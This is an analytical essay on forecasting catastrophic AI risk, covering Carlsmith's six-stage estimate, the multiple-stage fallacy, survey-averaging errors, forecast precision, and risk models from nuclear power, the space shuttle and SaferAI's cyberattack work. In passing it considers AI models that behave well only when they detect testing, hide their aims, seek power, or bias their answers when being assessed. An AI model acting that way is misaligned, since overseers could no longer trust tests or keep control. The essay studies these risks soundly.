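An expert's confidence does not show whether the conditions hold, because mistaken intuitions feel the same as correct ones. Kahneman and Klein add that experts are often skilled at some tasks in their field but not others. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail, and auditors may judge accounts receivable well but miss signs of fraud. People who get good feedback on short-term judgments can become overconfident about long-term ones, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

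Formulas do better than people in two kinds of setting. In the first, the cues are so weak that people have trouble finding them and applying them consistently, as in predicting which borrowers will default. In the second, events are so predictable that people go wrong mainly through occasional lapses of attention. But a formula needs a suitable list of variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, a benefit that justifies its cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change and make it obsolete.

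### A model's behavior next month

An engineer who works with an AI model every day could become skilled at predicting how it will behave next month. She sees many responses, often learns within minutes whether her expectation was right, and can try again. If the model stays the same, the patterns she has noticed should mostly hold. Her hunch that a certain kind of request will cause trouble may deserve trust even if she can't explain it, and interviews like those with the nurses might turn it into a written test. She could also build a formula from thousands of recorded responses and compare its predictions with her own.

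Her skill may not carry over to a different model or an unfamiliar use of the same one, just as firefighters can misjudge a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage. The feedback could also mislead her. If a model behaved well whenever it detected a test, every successful test would increase her confidence without making the model any safer to rely on, and her intuition would get worse with experience.

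### Benchmark scores next year

Benchmarks, standard tests of AI models' abilities, provide clear but slow feedback. Someone who makes one annual forecast for each of ten benchmarks gets only ten results a year, and those are not independent, because the same new models produce them. That is far less practice than a nurse or a fire commander gets. There is therefore little reason to trust intuition alone about next year's scores, even a leading researcher's.

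A formula is better suited to forecasting AI test scores, because scores are measurable, past results are available, and a trend line is easy to test on earlier years. Its main weakness is that it can fail when conditions change, for instance when developers adopt a new training method or scores approach the maximum. The renewal model made this kind of error in Germany when it projected growth in infections past the November peak. A sensible forecaster would start from the trend, adjust it for specific news, and record whether the adjustments helped.

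### Loss of human control

Neither condition holds for predicting whether people will permanently lose control of AI. This has never happened, so no one has been able to learn which signs precede it. Smaller incidents in which people regain control provide some feedback, but the causes of a recoverable failure may differ from those of a permanent one. The outcome would also depend on how governments and companies respond over many years, and Tetlock's experts did badly at similar long-term political forecasts.

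Predicting a model's behavior well therefore doesn't make an engineer an expert on this question, even though it concerns the same technology. Her knowledge is relevant to some of the arguments, but her success on short-term questions could make her overconfident about the long-term one.

A formula does no better than expert judgment here because there is no body of similar cases, people dispute which variables to include, and rapid changes in AI could make the formula obsolete before anyone tests it. So neither a long career in AI nor the use of a formula is enough to make an estimate credible. This does not imply that the probability is low or that all estimates are equally good.

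Kahneman and Klein suggest the premortem, which uses experts' knowledge without asking them for a probability. A team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. An AI company could do this before releasing a model. The purpose is to find weaknesses in the plan. Tetlock's scenario exercise produced inflated probabilities, which is a reason not to turn the list into a forecast.

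## How errors enter when a catastrophe is split into stages

At least ten reviews of Carlsmith's six-stage estimate of the risk from AI give numbers that differ from his, and the arguments over the estimate show how a calculation can go wrong even when its arithmetic is correct.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also plan with a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would let them do.

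Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities up to that point.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
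| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for the third premise reflects two doubts. Preventing unintended power-seeking may not be very hard, and ordinary testing may expose most dangerous systems before release unless they successfully hide their aims. But companies might overestimate their control of a profitable system, or knowingly take the risk because of competition.

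Carlsmith's estimate for the fourth premise depends on assuming the earlier ones. The premise involves $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a mistake that large, and smaller accidents would probably warn them first. But if the second and third premises are true, people have strong incentives to build APS systems, and the dangerous ones are tempting to use. Carlsmith says this raises the probability a lot, and he settles on 65%. For the fifth premise, he imagines a world that has already failed to heed its warnings. He thinks the situation would look dire, but that people might still bring it under control.

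### What the 80% refers to

One critic took the second premise to mean that Carlsmith saw only an 80% chance of anyone trying to build AI agents. Other readers pointed out that the premise is narrower, because it requires strong incentives to build systems with all three APS properties, and the critic accepted the correction. The remaining 20% mainly covers futures in which collections of specialized systems, or neural networks that do not plan in the relevant sense, do the work instead.

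Carlsmith uses the word "incentives" broadly. In his example, if people will buy tables and builders can only make flammable ones, there is an incentive to make flammable tables even if buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. By the same reasoning, there could be incentives to build APS systems even if customers only wanted the work done and didn't care about strategic awareness.

He does not say how strong the incentives must be. One reader who defended his wording gave the premise 90%, then thought 95% might be better. Another thought that spending more than $1 billion a year on the goal would be enough, and offered to bet against anyone who put the premise as low as 90%. They may have agreed about how much companies would spend and disagreed only about what counts as "strong".

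Settling this dispute would change the total only slightly. Raising the probability of the second premise to 95% increases the estimate from 5.1% to 6.1%, and raising it to 100% gives 6.4%.

### Small changes in every stage

Changing several premises at once has a much larger effect. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.12.

Subtracting ten points from each of them gives 1.8%. Few people could explain why a stage deserves 40% and not 50%, but a consistent shift of that size upward more than doubles the estimate, and the same shift downward cuts it by almost two-thirds.

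Carlsmith ran a similar test with low and high values he considered possible for each premise, and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He gives this instability as a reason not to put much weight on the numbers.

Faster AI progress alone cannot explain his later increase to more than 10%. Even if he had become certain of the first premise, the product would have risen only to 7.9%, or 9.9% with the two percentage points he allowed for other routes. He must have become more pessimistic about a later premise or about routes outside the model.

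### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's term "multiple-stage fallacy" covers three mistakes people make when estimating an outcome's probability in stages: failing to update enough on the earlier stages having occurred, avoiding extreme probabilities, and leaving out other routes to the outcome.

His example of the first mistake is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy*, Silver said in August 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. At 50% each, the two remaining stages would have left him with a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 75%.

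In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's view that Silver probably judged the later stages using the opinion of Trump he held in August, when he should have imagined what he would think of Trump after seeing him win for months. Yudkowsky adds that this is difficult even for someone who knows the rule, because people rarely change their minds as much over an imagined surprise as over a real one.

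The example is memorable partly because the forecast failed. Events with a 2% probability sometimes happen, and by March market traders knew more than the fact that Trump had survived, such as which rivals had dropped out. Showing that staged forecasts are usually too low would take a large sample of them, including those forgotten because the unlikely event did not occur.

Someone can make the second mistake without misunderstanding the subject. A person who won't go above 90% for any stage cannot give an event more than 53% if it has six stages, 35% if it has ten, or 12% if it has twenty. A person who knows nothing and gives each of six stages 50% gets 1.6%, which looks like a confident forecast that the event won't happen.

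General skepticism can have the same effect when a forecaster applies it at every stage. Carlsmith suspected that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that his friends' concern about AI had colored his thinking. He tried to allow for both in his probabilities but does not say how. If a forecaster cuts each of six factors by a tenth for reasons like these, the overall probability falls by 47%. A forecaster who wants to lower the overall probability by only a tenth should do so once, at the end.

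Leaving out other routes to catastrophe also makes the total too low. Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because some could happen even if not all six premises are true. For example, a laboratory might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. He adds a percentage point or two for such cases, but this doesn't cover catastrophes in which people misuse an AI that follows their instructions.

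### A five-stage estimate and its critic

A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has committed the fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and estimated the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that they can then defeat humanity:

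0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026.

Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this estimate makes all three mistakes. He objects most to the blogger's "outside view" of each step, which means judging it from general uncertainty without imagining the specific situation. To show the danger, he treats each of the next hundred years as a separate step and assumes a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each. Every figure sounds reassuring, but together they imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century.

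The blogger had anticipated this criticism. He said that his estimate for each stage assumed the earlier failures had already happened, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who had passed the first few stages was very likely to pass the rest.

His third stage most needs defending. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than he expected, which should make him less confident in the better methods as well. Yet he gives them the same 30% chance of failure. That could still be right, since the better methods might be good enough to offset the added difficulty. If the figure should be 60%, his total doubles to 5.2%.

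Harms also lists routes that the five stages omit, including a single rogue system among many safe ones and a gradual loss of human influence through competition. The largest may be deliberate misuse, which the blogger separately puts at 8%. An estimate of the risk from misaligned AI can reasonably leave out misuse, but a reader who took 2.6% for the total risk from AI would miss most of that risk.

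### Why the chain rule survives the criticism

Multiplying conditional probabilities is still valid despite these objections, and some events do require many things to happen. Critics of a six-factor estimate need to identify a factor that is too low or a missing route to catastrophe, because the number of factors alone does not show an error.

Carlsmith warns that forecasting the outcome directly, or from only a few premises, can hide how many things the conclusion depends on. He adds that finding a bias in one method does not show that another method is better.

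Listing separate ways a catastrophe could happen can make it seem more likely than it is, as in Tetlock's scenario exercise. Suppose a writer lists ten ways and gives each a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten depend on whether AI systems can escape human control, they may happen together or not at all, and the chance could be close to 10%. A writer who says only that a catastrophe could happen in many ways may also make it seem too likely, without giving any numbers.

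Listing the things that must go right for humanity to survive lowers the estimated chance of survival in the same way. If survival has eight independent requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of catastrophe is 83%. Choosing whether to list the requirements for disaster or for survival can therefore push the estimated risk down or up before anyone has considered the evidence.

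### How stages depend on each other

Stages are often related because they share a cause. Suppose half of all possible worlds are dangerous and half are safe. In the dangerous worlds, each of two stages has a 70% chance of happening, and in the safe worlds each has a 10% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of world this is should give each stage 40% when considering it alone. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, but the true chance that both stages happen is

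(0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 25%.

The forecaster went wrong by using 40% for the second stage. Once the first stage has happened, the chance that the world is dangerous rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the second stage then has a probability of

(0.875 × 0.7) + (0.125 × 0.1) = 62.5%.

Multiplying 0.4 by 0.625 gives the correct 25%.

The error grows with the number of stages. With six stages of this kind, multiplying the averages gives 0.4%, while the true figure is 5.9%, more than fourteen times as high. This problem differs from the correlated errors in the laboratory experiments because the forecaster has judged each stage correctly on its own.

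Dependence can also make the combined chance lower. If the first stage has a 70% chance and the second a 10% chance in half of the possible worlds, and these chances are swapped in the other half, the chance of both is only 7%. Something similar could happen with AI if early accidents frightened governments into strict controls. The $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fifth premise is a sign that control is failing, but it might also bring a serious response. We can't tell whether 40% is too low or too high just from knowing that his stages are related.

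### "Dissolving" AI risk

The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* used a version of Carlsmith's model to argue that the AI safety community greatly overestimates the danger. Its headline estimate was 1.6%. Its author, a health economist, entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

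The author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Because the contest assumed that AGI would exist, he dropped Carlsmith's first premise. He added a stage to exclude cases in which people deliberately use AGI to cause a catastrophe. The respondents' average answers were:

| Stage, assuming the earlier ones | Everyone | Experts |
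|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to cause a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
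| **Product of the averages** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **Asked directly for the overall risk** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

He then had a computer pick one answer at random for each of the six stages, usually from different people, and multiply the answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The essay concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world, with a small chance of living in a very dangerous one.

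The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no aliens. Estimates of the number of alien civilizations also multiply several very uncertain factors. In an illustration by Scott Alexander that the essay quotes, God flips a coin and creates 10 billion civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance of an empty sky, so the average is a poor guide to whether any civilizations exist.

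Readers objected that this reasoning does not apply to AI risk, because the uncertain quantity is already a probability. If a fair coin flip decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, the overall chance of extinction is the average of the two, 18%.

### Which average to use

The 1.6% depends on the essay's unusual choice of average, the geometric mean of odds. This method turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. An arithmetic mean instead adds the probabilities and divides by n.

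Suppose there is an equal chance that the risk is 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. In 200 such cases, we would expect about one catastrophe among the 100 with a 1% risk and about 49 among the 100 with a 49% risk. The total is about 50 in 200, so 25% is the right number for anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

The essay's results lead to the same conclusion. If there is a 5% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50%, such worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so it cannot be 1.6%.

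The geometric mean has a better justification when the numbers are different people's opinions about one event. It treats 99% and 99.99% as very different, as they are to someone who has to plan for failures, while the arithmetic mean hardly distinguishes them. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* defends the geometric mean on these grounds, though only weakly, and treats the spread of results as more important than any average. But it describes its samples as worlds we might live in, so they form a distribution over probabilities, which calls for the arithmetic mean.

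That mean was about 9.7%. When the computer draws a value for each stage independently, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the stages' arithmetic means, apart from sampling error, so uncertainty about the stages does not by itself lower the expected risk. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% looks so large because the essay also used geometric means of odds for the stages. This method raised the stage averages because many of the answers were close to 100%, and lowered the final average because most of the products were close to zero.

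### Mixing different people's answers

Combining answers from different people also removes any connection between one person's answers at different stages. Suppose one respondent gives 10% at each of the six stages and another gives 99%. Their answers multiply to one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer picks each stage's answer from either person at random, the average product is only 2.6%, because almost every mixture includes some of the 10% answers.

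In reply to readers, the author calculated what happened when he multiplied each respondent's own answers instead:

| Answers multiplied | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mixed across people | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Some respondents left questions blank, so the rows are not perfectly comparable, but mixing seems to have lowered the average risk by more than 40%. The essay acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". A few very low answers also had a lot of influence. Removing the lowest tenth raised the geometric mean to about 7%.

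The second table also casts doubt on the essay's claim that respondents were consistent. The geometric mean of odds was 23.2% when respondents estimated the overall risk directly, but 2.3% when their estimates for the individual stages were multiplied together. Largely the same people gave both sets of answers. Yudkowsky would predict this gap, but it could also mean that the direct answers were too high, or that respondents were counting routes to catastrophe that the stages left out.

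The essay's author makes a stronger argument for paying attention to the spread by imagining buying a house and learning that a bad electrician may have wired it. If he did, the house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year; otherwise, the chance is 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because the best response to either risk differs from the best response to the average. For AI, the essay recommends finding out whether people could contain a system that was trying to take power, which is also the question on which experts and other respondents disagreed most.

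This advice works only if the spread of answers reflects different possibilities that research could tell apart. Two respondents might both say 50% for different reasons. One might think that survival depends on pure chance, while the other is sure that alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible, but doesn't know which. The survey doesn't distinguish these views, even though research could be very valuable on the second and useless on the first.

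### What the structure fixes

Anyone who accepts a set of stages and a conditional probability for each is committed to the product of those probabilities, which cannot exceed any one of them. A reader who agrees with Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise cannot consistently put the risk from this route above 40%, however certain they are of the other premises. If they think the total risk is higher, they have to count other routes.

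Changing the stages can reveal inconsistencies too. In an appendix, Carlsmith reduces his argument to three premises by dropping the one about incentives and merging the last three. He assigns these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He rounds both this and the original 5.1% to about 5%. But every scenario that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, so the shorter version should give at least as high a probability. To make the two consistent, he would have to raise the shorter version's last factor from 20% to about 23%, or lower a probability in the longer version. The discrepancy is tiny compared with his uncertainty, but a single holistic estimate could not have revealed it.

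He can't work out from the arithmetic which of those numbers to change, how much a failure at one stage should alter his view of the next, or how many routes he has overlooked. His judgments on the last two can change the answer by far more than the half a percentage point between his two versions.

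## Whether precise risk figures claim more than is known

Carlsmith rounds his 5.1% estimate to "about 5%", and few people would object to the rounding. Some critics think even 5% is too precise. They say nobody can tell a 5% risk from a 10% risk on questions like this, so "unlikely" would be more honest. Researchers have tested a similar claim on political forecasts.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

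In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts to imitate vaguer language and measured how much their Brier scores worsened. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project and covered 380 yes-or-no questions.

The coarsest version had two categories, to imitate phrases like "we judge", which intelligence analysts use to signal only that something is probably true. Forecasts below 50% became 25%, and those above 50% became 75%. Another version had three categories, for low, moderate and high confidence. The finest had seven, from "remote" to "almost certain". Friedman and colleagues tested it with equal categories and with those of the official US intelligence scale, which are narrower at the ends. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score, which is higher when forecasts are less accurate.

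| Forecasters | Original score | Seven official categories | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding made every group less accurate, and it hurt the best forecasters most. The superforecasters' error scores rose by a median of 10% with seven equal categories and 142% with two. These increases look large partly because their scores were already so low. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, over 150 times as high.

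Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that superforecasters' forecasts became less accurate even when rounded to the nearest ten percentage points, which suggests that superforecasters can reliably distinguish at least a dozen levels of probability. This justifies only moderate precision, since telling 5.1% from 5.4% would require much finer distinctions. Extra digits do little harm to a forecaster's score, but they mislead readers who take them as a sign of extra knowledge. If the true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the error adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty, so saying 5.1% when the truth is 5% adds one millionth of a point.

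The results for extreme forecasts matter most for AI risk. When Friedman and colleagues used seven equal categories to round forecasts below about 14% or above about 86%, the superforecasters' median score got 32% worse. The median score for forecasters as a whole got slightly better, because many people who said 1% or 99% were too confident and rounding moved their forecasts toward the middle.

The volunteers in Friedman and colleagues' study made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and the researchers say their data cannot show whether precision helps with forecasts several years ahead. The volunteers could also learn from their results, but forecasters of AI catastrophe get no such feedback. The study has too few questions to show whether anyone can distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor accept numbers in geopolitics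 but reject them for AI catastrophe.

### When the model itself may be wrong

A calculated risk is only correct if the calculation is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg expressed this as a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about risks with low probabilities and high stakes. If X is the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is flawed) × P(flawed).

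Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1%. The total is

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A more elaborate model that lowered the first figure to one in a billion would hardly change the total.

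A careful calculation can still be wrong if it rests on a false assumption. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute little to the explosion.

Model uncertainty changes estimates like Carlsmith's much less than it changes very low ones. If there is a 20% chance that his model is badly flawed, his 5.1% estimate rises to 6.1% when the risk given a flaw is 10%, and falls to 4.3% when that risk is 1%. For a skeptic whose model gives a risk of 0.001%, the same 20% chance of a flaw, with a 1% risk if there is one, raises the estimate to 0.2%, two hundred times the original.

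The formula requires two new judgments, the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is. Yudkowsky objected to the Large Hadron Collider argument because its speaker seemed to have invented numbers of this kind. In the one-in-a-million example, replacing both 1% guesses with 0.1% reduces the total from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500,000. The formula can't settle which guesses are right, but it does show that anyone who claims a total risk of one in a million has to believe that the two numbers multiplied together are below one in a million too.

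### Nuclear reactors

Engineers have estimated the risk of disasters that had not yet happened, and some of those estimates can now be compared with what happened later. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop of 22 experts, describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and traces it back to combinations of broken parts and human errors.

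Such trees can greatly understate risk when failures share a cause. Suppose a cooling pump stops if its power supply fails, which has a 1% chance, or if its valve sticks, which has a 2% chance. The chance that the pump stops is 0.01 + 0.02 − (0.01 × 0.02) = 2.98%. A plant with two independent pumps would lose both about 0.09% of the time. If both pumps use the same power supply, the figure is about 1.04%, nearly twelve times as high. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to insulation with a candle while checking for air leaks, and the fire damaged cables serving several safety systems at once.

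The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its executive summary compared the public's risk of dying in a reactor accident with the risk of being killed by a meteorite. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979.

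Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred years in total, so the study's figure implied about a 2% chance of such an accident by then. One accident is evidence against the figure but does not prove it wrong.

The accident at Three Mile Island nonetheless improved the study's reputation. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, while the study had drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, both of which were involved in the accident. The commission later used such models widely. The study had identified important weaknesses even though its overall probability estimate was unreliable.

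### The space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman found a much larger disagreement at NASA while investigating the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed about once in 25 flights.

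The engineers gave Feynman their estimates after the Challenger accident, so later flights are a fairer test of them. NASA lost one shuttle, Columbia, in the next 110 flights, which fits a risk of 1 in 100 per flight well. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing any shuttle in those 110 flights would have been about 1 in 900.

In his memoirs, Feynman describes a NASA document that gave failure probabilities for individual parts, some as low as 1 in 10 million. He concluded that someone had chosen them to produce a total of 1 in 100,000. If he was right, the document only appeared to derive the total from the parts, and each extra digit made a predetermined answer look better supported. The engineers, who knew the hardware well, gave far more accurate estimates without explaining them. A simple base rate from earlier rockets would also have come much closer than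 the managers' figure.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has adapted these engineering methods to AI. Its method multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts per attacker, the success rate and the damage per successful attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

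The team splits the chance of success into steps, such as breaking into a network and then moving between its computers. It first estimates each step without AI, then asks experts to suppose that attackers have an AI system that can solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. The tasks come from two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. For each task, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

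Questioning experts this way takes a lot of work. One model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies had ten factors and five tasks for each, so every expert had to answer 50 questions. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They answered separately, discussed their reasons and answered again.

For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and asking it for estimates. One human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values. The team could compare simulated and human experts on the ransomware model, where the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. The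 human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

A computer then combines the estimates by repeatedly drawing values from the ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Each run uses only one expert's ranges. This avoids the distortion in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which came from mixing different people's answers.

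Some results were odd. In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Another was that they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones for attacks without AI. For quantities, the method calculates the average as

(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a and b are the ends of the range and m is the most likely value. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack without AI most likely costs $1 million but could cost anything from nothing to $25 million. The average is (0 + 4 + 25)/6, or $4.8 million. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely cost to $1.2 million but gives a range of $0.5 million to $2.5 million, the average falls to $1.3 million. The expert expects a typical attack to do more damage, but the model reports less risk.

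Murray and colleagues found this problem by tracing the total back to its parts. They describe their results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The spread of simulated losses also leaves out some of the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues say in their paper on the method that they assign zero probability to any route to a successful attack that the model does not include. They add that the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, so the method probably underestimates the total where rare attacks do enormous damage. The simulation shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result, but it has no equivalent of the second term in the formula from *Probing the Improbable*, the risk if the model itself is flawed.

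### Checking a model before the disaster

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that, because there have been no past AI catastrophes, nobody can show that a risk model is accurate until they can compare it with the outcomes it is meant to help prevent.

Modelers can still run partial checks, such as finding out which inputs matter most or testing a single step. For example, a trial could measure how much better novice hackers perform with an AI system, and researchers could compare the result with the model's estimate for that step.

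As a simpler check, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI sent one of their reviewers, a cybersecurity expert, twelve probabilities. They had secretly falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for them, and he disputed all three. The result is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert and only estimates of attacks without AI, which have a history he could draw on.

Some predictions could eventually be publicly shown to be wrong. One of SaferAI's models implies a substantial rise in certain ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve every BountyBench task, and Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. If no such rise occurred, the researchers would have reason to review the model. They would still have trouble showing that AI had caused any rise that did occur, because AI systems and criminals' methods are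 changing at the same time.

Adding detail can make a model less reliable because it creates more possible relationships between factors. Five factors form ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors form 45. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that fine detail may give "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. The paper recommends comparing several models built on different assumptions. Two models' estimates of the expected damage might differ tenfold, but if the same one of three defenses prevents the most damage in both, that result could help a company choose between them.

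The intended use of a model also affects how good it has to be. Any set of scenarios leaves some out, so the workshop's participants thought that many current methods may produce only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a company decide what to fix first, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release. Using simulated experts is also a problem because it relies on AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems. The paper raises the concern that more capable systems might recognize when they are part of an assessment and give biased answers.

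### What regulators and developers say

US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly without a break for about 114,000 years to reach that total. Such a precise figure has some meaning because components have long test records and airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year. There are no comparable test or operating records for catastrophic harm from AI.

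Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models are supposed to model and estimate the most serious risks using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that the code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are. The code also accepts verbal estimates, such as "moderate", as well as probabilities, so a developer can model a risk and still report it without a number.

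AI developers have often preferred words to numbers when describing risk. In 2024, OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model "low" on cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and "medium" on persuasion. These ratings described what the model could do, not the probability of harm, though a reader could easily take "low" to mean that harm was unlikely. In 2025, Anthropic described the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions as "very low, but not completely negligible". One reader might take this to mean a 1 in 100 chance and another a 1 in 100,000 chance.

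A company may reasonably avoid publishing a number if it has no good basis for choosing one figure over another, because any figure could suggest that it had measured the risk. But a verbal rating is very hard to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and nothing happens, the modelers have to explain the error, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" could fit almost any outcome.

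### Words and ranges as alternatives

Vague wording has contributed to at least one famous mistake. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, America's military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's writer expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable.

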